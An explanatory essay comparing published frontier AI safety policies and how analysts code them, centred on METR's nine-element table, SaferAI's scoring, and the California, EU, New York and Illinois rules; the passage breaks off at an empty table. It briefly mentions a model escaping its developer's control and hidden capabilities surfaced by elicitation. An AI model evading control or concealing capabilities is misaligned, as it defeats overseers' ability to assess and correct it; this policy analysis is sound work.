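# Common-element comparisons of frontier AI safety policies and their coding choices

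## What are frontier AI safety policies, and what does it mean to code them?

A frontier AI safety policy is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. The industry uses "frontier" for general-purpose models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. The risks are large-scale, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks on infrastructure. Companies use different names for these documents. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, and Magic, a smaller company that works on coding models, an AGI Readiness Policy.

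Since 2024, several groups of analysts have compared the policies by noting which components each one contains. They usually present the results in a table, with a mark wherever an analyst found the component. These tables are quick to read, but they can make the policies look very similar. Each mark reflects an analyst's decision that a particular passage fits a particular category. Two policies can receive the same mark for very different passages, so anyone who relies on the table needs to know how the analysts decided what to mark.

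### Where the policies came from

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first policy to September 2023. For some months, companies acted individually.

That changed on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. Under the terms, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable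 without adequate mitigation, explain how it will keep risks below them, and set out a process for when a model crosses one. "In the extreme", it must not develop or deploy the model at all. It must also assign roles and resources to this work, and explain whether and how outsiders take part.

The commitments are voluntary and let each company choose how to define its thresholds. A company may base them on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or some other factor. Two signatories could therefore both keep the promise to set thresholds while measuring different things.

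Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government's official web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last recorded additions on 7 February 2025. The number of companies with a published frontier AI safety policy more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). METR also counted twelve in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's list includes ten of the original sixteen signatories and omits the other six, among them Mistral AI and Samsung.

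### What the policies contain

Four components come up in nearly every comparison. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer will strengthen its protections. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared sets one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Model weight security* covers measures against theft or leakage of the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. *Deployment mitigations* are protections for a model that the public can use, such as training it to refuse certain requests, screening its inputs and outputs, or restricting who has access. *Governance* covers who in the company decides, who checks the decision, and how the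 company may change the policy.

The policies tie these components together with if-then rules. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR excerpts at length, if a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, then OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. OpenAI must also have appropriate security controls in place while it is developing the model.

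Either half of such a rule can be precise or loose. Here the "if" is fairly specific, even setting the tools a novice could have used in 2021 as the baseline, but the "then" depends on what OpenAI considers sufficient. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe a stricter version in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, borrowed from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They want measurable indicators for both the level of risk and how well the protections work, and a commitment to pause if the protections cannot reach the required level.

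### What the law now requires

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in California on 29 September 2025, made the voluntary practice a duty for the largest developers. The duty applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish what the statute calls a frontier AI framework, which must address catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025),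 lists ten topics that the framework must address.

In Europe, the equivalent list is in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which became final on 10 July 2025. Providers of general-purpose models can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also show it by other means. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The table compares the two lists of duties.

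| Topic | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | How the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Criteria for acceptable risk, including measurable tiers based on capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached, and a justification |
| Protections | How it applies mitigations in light of its assessments | Which safety and security mitigations each tier calls for, at a high level |
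| Model weights | How it secures unreleased weights against tampering and theft | Part of the security mitigations for each tier |
| Decision to proceed | How it reviews assessments and mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use | How it uses the tiers to decide whether risk is acceptable |
| Governance | Internal practices that ensure the framework is carried out | Who holds responsibility for assessing and mitigating risk |
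| Outside parties | Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to proceed |
| Updates | What triggers an update; review at least yearly | The process for updates; a changelog with reasons for each |
| Other named items | Use of standards and best practices; response to safety incidents; risks from internal use | Forecasts of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far; points at which lighter tests take place |

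The Code is more demanding than SB 53 on thresholds. A signatory has to make its tiers measurable and justify them, whereas a developer in California only has to describe its approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a legislative hearing on the bill, states that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A framework with a weak threshold could apparently satisfy the statute as well as one with a strong threshold, provided that it contains the required description.

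California, however, requires more to be made public than the Code does. Developers must publish the framework itself on their websites, though they can redact it for trade secrets, security and a few other reasons. Under the Code, signatories must give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, unredacted access within five business days, but they only have to publish a summarised version "as necessary". An analyst who compares public documents may therefore see less of a company's European framework than the regulator does.

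New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) adds very little to the list of topics a framework must cover. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026; it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's ten topics almost word for word. A difference in wording may matter, though, because New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Most of the new requirements are outside the framework. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and file a disclosure statement with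 the state every two years. The list of topics could still grow, since New York's Department of Financial Services may consider further publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized". Because of that similarity alone, the documents written under them will probably share many headings.

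### What it means to code a policy

Coding a document means assigning passages of its text to categories under stated rules, so that a researcher can count and compare documents that differ in length, layout and vocabulary. Political scientists code party manifestos this way, and sociologists code interviews.

The researcher first picks a *unit of text*, the piece that receives a label, which may be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. If the unit is the whole policy, one sentence in an appendix gets the same label as a ten-page chapter. The researcher then chooses the *categories* to look for, such as model weight security. A category's *granularity* is how broad ("security") or narrow ("encrypts stored weights") it is. The *codebook* defines each category, ideally with examples of what counts, what does not, and how to settle borderline cases. The *coder* is the person or language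 model that applies the codebook to the text.

In *presence coding*, the coder records only whether the policy contains the element. In *graded scoring*, the coder gives the element a number or a grade for how strong, detailed or firm it is.

Suppose one company writes, "We will pause training if a model reaches a critical threshold before its safeguards are ready." A second company writes the same sentence, but with "may consider pausing" in place of "will pause". If a codebook has a yes-or-no category called "addresses pausing", both companies get a yes and look identical in the finished table. But only the first has committed to pausing, and the second could continue training without violating its policy.

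Graded scoring would separate the two sentences, for instance by giving two points for a firm commitment, one for a possibility and none for silence. A narrower yes/no category would also separate them. If the category is "commits to pausing", a sentence that uses "may" would not qualify, or coders could at least dispute whether it does. The problem with the invented table therefore comes as much from the wording of the category as from the yes/no format. Presence coding with a precise definition can be more informative than a five-point scale with a vague one.

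Wording of this kind is common in real policies. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies hedge on major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". This wording now matters legally because SB 53 exposes a developer to fines of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a company that has promised only to consider a pause has committed to little that it could violate. Stelling and colleagues note, though, that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

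Finer scoring takes more work and judgement. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores so that others could check them. They also warn that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. This limit applies to any method of coding, since coders see only the text.

### Who uses the comparisons

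Companies that have to write a policy can use a comparison as a checklist. A simple list is enough for this, because the drafter mostly needs to know which subjects to cover. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) goes further by providing a model policy for an imaginary developer, which anyone may copy freely. It draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on METR's own list of common elements.

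Researchers use comparisons to describe current practice and find gaps in it. Stelling and colleagues list three organisations that had already analysed common elements without scoring them: the UK AI Safety Institute, METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They also argue that such work can support reform, because one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against the claim that it is impractical and gives competitors a concrete example. This argument requires that the company has really committed to the measure, which a mark of "present" alone may not establish.

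Legislators make the broadest claims. In the findings that open SB 53 in AGORA's copy, the California legislature declared that the major developers had already made publishing such frameworks "an industry best practice". It added that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, and gave this as a reason for a mandatory rule. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same wording. Neither text cites a comparison of frameworks in support. SB 53 also requires each developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, but does not identify those practices. A developer or regulator trying to identify them could easily turn to a table of common elements, and would then be treating what most policies mention as what the industry agrees on.

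## How does METR's list of common elements work, and what does it report?

METR has published four editions of its list of common elements, in August 2024, November 2024, March 2025 and December 2025. The December 2025 edition is the latest, since METR's *Updates*, its running list of publications, shows no newer one as of November 2026. For that edition, METR looked for nine elements in the policies of twelve companies and named the companies whose policies contain each one. It found 89 matches out of a possible 108.

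### From three policies to twelve

In August 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies that met METR's description. METR mentioned Magic's policy only in a footnote. It identified eight themes shared by all three detailed policies and quoted passages from each company under each theme. It did not include a table showing which policies contained each theme, which would have told readers nothing because METR had chosen themes that appeared in all three.

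The November edition kept the same three companies and eight themes. Anthropic had rewritten its policy since the August edition, so METR replaced the quotations from it. METR also updated the background, removing its August statement that language models gave little more help with biological weapons than a search engine. It now reported that OpenAI had rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models "medium risk" because they could help experts plan known biological threats.

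By March 2025 there were twelve policies, and METR's purpose had changed to checking whether the nine additional policies contained "the same components we previously identified". It added a table of the results. It also changed "covered threat models" to "capability thresholds" and split "conditions for halting development and deployment" into two elements, which increased the total from eight elements to nine.

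Both changes matter for the counts. A threat model is an account of how an AI model could lead to serious harm. METR's March edition lists the threat models of all twelve companies, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the policies. A row for covering threat models could therefore have included all twelve companies. The new name suits the element better, since METR had defined it in terms of thresholds from the start.

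Splitting the halting category has a larger effect. In the December table, nine companies have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Six companies have both, and eleven have at least one. If METR had kept a single row for halting, the count would have been six or eleven, depending on whether it included companies with only one of the two.

The December 2025 edition covers the same companies and elements. METR added passages from the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 alongside the company quotations. Some marks changed, raising the total from 84 to 89.

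### The nine elements

The table lists each element with a short version of METR's definition, the December count for all twelve policies, and the count without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Element | What METR looks for | Of all 12 policies | Of the 9 added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections | 9 | 6 |
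| Model weight security | Measures that keep unauthorised people from getting the weights | 11 | 8 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access, or changes to the model, that prevent unauthorised use of dangerous capabilities | 12 | 9 |
| Halting deployment | Commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before adequate protections are in place | 9 | 6 |
| Halting development | Commitments to stop developing a model in the same circumstances | 8 | 5 |
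| Capability elicitation | Intentions to test a model in a way that brings out its full capabilities | 7 | 4 |
| Evaluation frequency | Concrete timelines for when and how often tests must take place | 9 | 6 |
| Accountability | Intentions to set up internal and external oversight of how the company carries out its policy | 12 | 9 |
| Updating | Intentions to revise the policy periodically | 12 | 9 |

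These definitions set different standards: METR looks for a commitment in the two halting elements and "concrete timelines" in evaluation frequency, but only an intention in accountability and updating. The lower standard may help explain why all twelve companies have those last two elements. It cannot be the whole explanation, because capability elicitation also requires only an intention and is the rarest element on the list.

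Elicitation means trying hard to find out everything a model can do before judging how dangerous it is. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may look harmless in a test, even though someone who got around the refusals could still use its harmful abilities. Testers can address this by training the model not to refuse, giving it tools such as the ability to run code, or improving the prompts.

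The companies that METR marks as covering elicitation describe it in very different levels of detail. In the policy METR quotes, Anthropic says it will test models without the safety training that could hide their abilities and will, at a minimum, train them further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds of a model's critical capabilities, but the quoted passage names no technique.

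Commitments on evaluation frequency vary too. Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. Anthropic runs a full assessment when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it fully assessed. It defines this as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power) or six months of accumulated improvements to an existing model. Magic, which had not yet deployed a frontier model, promised to add a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. All three companies have the same mark, although Magic's promise had no practical effect until a model reached that score.

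### Six companies with the same profile

METR arranges its table by element and gives no totals for companies. Sorting the December marks by company produces these profiles:

| Company | Elements present | Elements missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft | 9 each | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment, capability elicitation |
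| xAI | 6 | Halting development, capability elicitation, evaluation frequency |
| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds, model weight security, halting development, capability elicitation |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Capability thresholds, halting deployment, capability elicitation, evaluation frequency |
| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds, halting deployment, halting development, capability elicitation, evaluation frequency |

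Half of the companies have every element, so the table doesn't distinguish between them, but the quotations show differences. Microsoft and Google DeepMind, for instance, both have marks for halting deployment and halting development. Microsoft writes that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices catch up. The passage METR quotes for Google DeepMind contains no promise to pause. Instead, it gives examples of when the company would consider the risk acceptable enough to continue. One of the security examples is a judgement that the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks.

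The totals for the other companies can be misleading in a different way, because companies with the same total can have different elements. Naver and NVIDIA each have five, but they share only deployment mitigations, accountability and updating, which every company has. Naver has conditions for halting deployment, while NVIDIA has conditions for halting development. Neither has capability thresholds, even though METR defines halting in terms of dangerous capabilities emerging before the protections are ready. NVIDIA's mark for halting development is based on a passage about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary.

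The companies also differ much more on some rows than on others. The three elements that every company has account for 36 of the 89 marks, and only Naver differs from the rest on weight security. Nearly all of the variation is in the other five rows, which cover capability thresholds, the two kinds of halting, elicitation and evaluation frequency.

### How the categories arose

METR took its categories from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then looked for them in the policies of the other nine companies. The three original companies therefore had every element at the start. They have since revised their policies and still had every element in December 2025, but this doesn't show how far the elements have spread to other companies.

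The nine policies added in 2025 are a better guide than the full table. METR found 62 of a possible 81 marks in them, or 77%, compared with 82% for all twelve policies. The overall difference is modest, but a majority of all the companies have the elicitation element (seven of twelve), while only a minority of the added companies do (four of nine).

The choice of categories also affects what a low total means, because the list measures how closely a policy resembles the three that METR read in 2024. Cohere has the fewest marks, with four. METR notes that Cohere's policy focuses on risks to the businesses that use its models. Its concerns include insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. The low total does not show whether Cohere has thought less about safety or has written about different dangers, though a reader could reasonably argue that a frontier AI safety policy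 ought to deal with catastrophic risk and mark Cohere down for that.

The list also can't capture ideas that appeared only in later policies, however many companies adopted them. The table has no row for helping customers with their own safety tests, which Cohere offers to do before they launch a product, or for numerical limits on a model's behaviour. xAI says it will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. METR quotes this limit under both capability thresholds and halting deployment and gives xAI a mark for each, but a company could earn both marks without giving a number. Elsewhere in the text, METR notes that xAI and Magic rely on quantitative benchmarks much more than most companies.

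### What lies behind a mark

Each element has its own chapter in the December edition. METR defines the element, explains why it matters, and quotes the relevant passages company by company, usually with page numbers. Passages from the Code of Practice and California's SB 53 come at the end. METR found matching text in the Code for all nine elements, but in SB 53 for all except halting development and elicitation. A drafter who follows the list would therefore cover some subjects that SB 53 does not clearly require.

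The chapters contain much that the table leaves out. For example, the table has a single mark for capability thresholds, but METR explains in the text that Anthropic has not set a threshold for cyberattacks and treats them as a subject for further investigation.

METR does not publish decision rules for marking an element as present. It gives no minimum wording, no examples of passages that fell short, and no explanation of how it decided borderline cases. Readers have to infer the standard from the definitions and quotations, which are not always consistent. In March 2025 METR defined the updating element as an intention to update the policy periodically, "with protocols detailing how this will be done". Microsoft promises a discussion of possible improvements every six months and names the executive who reviews any changes. Cohere says only that it will update its document as it develops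 new best practices. METR marks the element as present for both companies, so it evidently did not require the protocols mentioned in its definition.

One passage can also count toward two marks. Microsoft's sentence about pausing appears under both halting elements, as does a G42 sentence that covers deployment in one half and development in the other. This is reasonable, since both companies address both subjects, but it means that a policy's nine marks may come from fewer than nine passages.

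A missing mark in METR's table does not prove that a company has failed to address an element. METR warns that it "may have overlooked a relevant element" and that companies may cover some matters, such as internal governance, in separate documents. It calls the report "descriptive, not prescriptive" and adds that a gap between a policy and the law does not necessarily mean that the company is breaking the law. It also cautions that "each policy is unique and reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management". The table itself does not include these warnings.

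The summary is less reliable than the chapters. The December 2025 summary still refers to "all three policies", although the report covers twelve. The phrase was already in the March edition, in a passage that began with the findings of METR's original report. Someone who reads only the summary could mistake a description of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's policies for a description of the whole industry's. METR also overstates some findings in its conclusion, where it writes that "nearly every policy" describes capability thresholds, although a quarter of them do not.

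### METR's own part in the policies

METR helped create the practice it describes. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which METR published under its earlier name, ARC Evals, set out five parts of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The nine elements fit quite easily under these headings. Capability thresholds are limits, model weight security and deployment mitigations are protections, elicitation and evaluation frequency belong to evaluation, and halting is a response. Updating comes under accountability because METR wanted assurance that companies would not change their policies in a rushed or opaque way.

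METR presents the nine elements as what it found in the policies, and its quotations from them support this. But at least one of the three policies that supplied the categories, Anthropic's, was partly modelled on METR's own proposal for what a policy should contain. When Anthropic announced the policy in September 2023, it thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for its expertise and said that the organisation's framework had "inspired our approach".

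But the 2023 proposal was more demanding than the later list. For accountability, METR wanted outsiders to be able to verify that a company was keeping its commitments, and third parties to have opportunities to criticise the policy. In the 2025 table, accountability is a single mark that all twelve companies have.

METR has also advised developers directly. G42 says that it built its framework in collaboration with METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Of the six companies with all nine elements, three supplied the categories and a fourth, G42, had METR's help in writing its policy. In *Published company policies*, its index of the documents, METR offers support to other frontier developers that are considering a policy and stresses that inclusion is not an endorsement.

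These connections give METR some interest in showing that its idea has caught on. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models, and it has a conflict-of-interest policy for its assessments of companies. Because it quotes the policies at length, readers can check most of its marks. The list now influences the policies it is used to assess, which is a harder problem. METR drew on the list for its example framework, and a company that started from that text would probably get most of the nine marks before making any difficult decisions.

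## Which companies and documents are compared?

METR and SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, compare the same twelve companies. SaferAI says it includes companies that made the Seoul commitment to publish a policy and then published one. METR does not state a rule, but all twelve companies meet SaferAI's, including Magic and NVIDIA, which made the commitment after the summit.

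This leaves out eight of the twenty signatories. Stelling and colleagues list six that had not published a policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. The other two are IBM and Samsung. METR mentions in a footnote that both have published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments, but it does not code them or explain why not. Stelling and colleagues do not count either company among the twelve that published a policy or the six that did not.

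The rule also excludes companies that never signed, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, however capable their models are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead selects companies mainly for the capability of their models. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, used a public leaderboard from April 2026 and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Four of the nine companies it chose (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) have no published policy. The index leaves out seven of METR's twelve companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. METR's list is therefore better for studying how companies followed through on the Seoul promise, while the institute's list better covers the companies whose models are most likely to need a policy.

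### Who has published since

The table gives the latest known position of the companies outside METR's twelve.

| Company | Signed at Seoul? | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | No known policy as of September 2026 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No published policy as of June 2026; has signed the EU Code |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Yes | No published policy as of June 2026; has signed a Chinese industry pledge |
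| IBM, Samsung | Yes | Each has a document that METR calls similar to the twelve but has not coded |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No published policy as of June 2026; both have signed the Chinese pledge |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No | Has its own framework; published a risk analysis in February 2026 |

The June dates come from the Future of Life Institute, which stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The September date comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their policies. It still counted twelve developers with a policy, but it is weaker evidence about the four companies in the first row because Zhu was studying existing policies and wasn't checking the signatories without one.

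SB 53 has led Anthropic and OpenAI to publish additional documents, but both already had policies, so the list did not grow. The EU Code might not add Mistral either, because signatories do not have to publish their full frameworks. But Mistral's signature does not prove that it has an unpublished framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's safety duties currently apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, so a signatory without such a model would not need a framework.

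The Chinese pledge comes from a research institute under China's industry ministry. Its signatories promise to test their models' reliability in fields such as healthcare and finance, and to strengthen their assessment of misuse in "frontier fields". The Future of Life Institute showed the pledge to its graders for reference but did not treat it as any company's own policy. This seems right, since a joint pledge cannot show how any one company would respond to a dangerous test result.

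*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), written for Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses the risks of current models. The report is a risk analysis rather than a policy, but the framework behind it would be a natural candidate for coding. A comparison limited to Seoul signatories would exclude that framework.

### Twelve companies or twenty?

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it coded, or 75%. If the eight uncoded signatories count as having no thresholds, the share is 45% of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul.

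Capability thresholds appear in 75% of the published policies, a figure that a company drafting its own policy would want to know. METR's coding shows published capability thresholds for 45% of the companies that made the Seoul promise. This second figure is the better starting point for judging how well voluntary commitments work, because the 75% leaves out every company that failed to publish a policy.

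However, 45% is a lower bound. METR did not code the IBM and Samsung documents, and if both contain capability thresholds, the share rises to eleven of twenty, or 55%. The other six uncoded companies may also have thresholds that they have not published. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) controllable, but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached that level. Such a plan need not include thresholds, but it shows that a company can have safety plans it has not published. If all eight uncoded companies had thresholds, the share would be seventeen of twenty, or 85%.

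The Seoul terms do not require thresholds to be based on capabilities, so the 45% figure does not mean that the other 55% broke their promise to set thresholds.

The same calculation changes the other rows of METR's table. Deployment mitigations, accountability and updating appear in all twelve policies, which cover only 60% of signatories. Conditions for halting development appear in 67% of policies, but only 40% of signatories have a policy that includes them. For capability thresholds, the figure is 56% among the Future of Life Institute's nine companies, because five of them have policies and METR found thresholds in all five.

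### Companies with more than one document

An analyst must also decide which document represents a company. On 19 December 2025 Anthropic, which already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. This made Anthropic the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

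Anthropic's compliance framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy do not cover the same risks, although Anthropic describes much of the framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. The Future of Life Institute read the spring 2026 versions of both and found that the compliance framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks. The Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for automated research and development, which the institute does not list among the compliance framework's risks. A coder looking for cyberattacks could therefore mark Anthropic as "present" or "absent", depending on which document they read.

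Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it more comprehensive. Zhu also treats it as the main document, but uses the compliance framework to check whether commitments that disappeared from it had moved elsewhere. For example, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits to the compliance framework in the February 2026 revision, so an analyst who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy would conclude that Anthropic had dropped them.

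OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. Its Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, and in May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The newer document is the framework that SB 53 requires, and it also publicly summarizes the framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current law.

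Which of OpenAI's two documents to code depends on the research question. The Preparedness Framework better describes OpenAI's overall approach to severe risks, but the Frontier Governance Framework better reflects what California could enforce, because OpenAI has designated it as its framework under SB 53. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may not expose the company to the same fines.

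The Future of Life Institute's comparison was uneven because it combined Anthropic's two documents but listed only the Preparedness Framework for OpenAI. OpenAI's newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, came out six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. Its omission may have affected the findings on incident reporting. The institute credits Anthropic with procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, citing Anthropic's compliance framework. For OpenAI, it records "no written requirement to notify any external body", citing the company's response to a survey sent out on 20 April, more than five weeks before the Frontier Governance Framework was published. Since SB 53 requires a framework to cover the response to safety incidents, the finding on OpenAI may have been out of date when the index appeared in July.

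A new title can also make one document look like two. The institute lists both Meta's Frontier AI Framework and its Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026, while Zhu treats the second as the next version of the first. Meta labelled the second "Version 2", which supports Zhu's reading.

An analyst could avoid most of these problems by coding all of a company's current documents and recording which document each passage came from. Without that record, readers could not tell a legal commitment from a voluntary one.

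### Why leave out model cards?

When developers release a model, they often publish a model card, also called a system card, that describes how they tested the model and what they found. SaferAI used model cards and research papers in its first assessment in 2024, but Stelling and colleagues limited the later study to policies.

The comparison relies on policies rather than model cards for three reasons. A policy is a formal, continuing commitment, whereas a model card may describe something the company did only once. Companies also publish very different amounts of material, which could favour the larger ones. Model cards vary in detail even between models from the same company, so they are hard to score consistently. Older research poses a similar problem. In 2022 Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers. If its current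 policy does not mention the practice, a scorer cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it or abandoned it after an experiment.

The main objection to this restriction is that it can misrepresent what companies do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with careful internal practices and a brief policy may score too low, and one that breaks detailed promises may score too high. xAI, for example, committed in its policy to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The restriction can also change how companies rank. SaferAI ranks Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on a wider range of evidence, puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

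A company may take precautions without having a policy, and a comparison of published policies would not include them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model so that it could do safety testing, because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

The Future of Life Institute deals with the problem by grading published policies separately from the tests that companies have run on their current models. The distinction affects the results, since Anthropic leads on policies and OpenAI on testing. But the institute does not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. For weight security, a company's written policy may be most of what an outsider can see.

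SaferAI's choice is reasonable for a study of what companies have promised, but it would not suit a study of what they do.

### Policies with different purposes

Even when each company has only one document, the documents may differ in purpose. METR notes that Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophic risks. Cohere's, written with its business customers in mind, also covers malware and child sexual exploitation. NVIDIA's covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination. The risk categories NVIDIA applies to a model depend on the model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy.

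This is a sensible way to assess a product, but it may not produce a capability threshold because the same ability may call for different precautions in different products.

These two documents account for nine of the nineteen missing marks in METR's table. Without them, capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and evaluation frequency would each appear in nine of ten policies (90%) instead of nine of twelve (75%). Much of the apparent disagreement on these three elements is therefore between companies writing mainly about catastrophic risk and companies writing about a broader set of product risks.

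Cohere and NVIDIA both promised at Seoul to write about severe risks, but they wrote about something else. If a comparison is meant to check whether signatories did what they promised, excluding these two companies would hide part of the answer.

Cohere also left out some severe risks deliberately. Stelling and colleagues quote Cohere as rejecting radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". They gave Cohere little credit for this explanation, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying the risks they excluded.

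NVIDIA covers several of the same catastrophic risks as the other developers, so an analyst interested only in those risks could reasonably keep NVIDIA and drop Cohere. Capability thresholds would then appear in nine of eleven policies, or 82%. METR included both companies but left out IBM and Samsung. It cannot have strictly required a focus on catastrophic risk, since it included Cohere, and it does not say what IBM's and Samsung's documents lacked.

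## How much depends on the version that is read?

Companies revise their policies, so a comparison describes only the versions its analysts read. Two companies published revisions while Stelling and colleagues were conducting their study. METR published its latest table in December 2025, and six of the twelve companies it covers have since replaced the policy that METR coded.

| Company | Version METR coded | Newest known version |
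|---|---|---|
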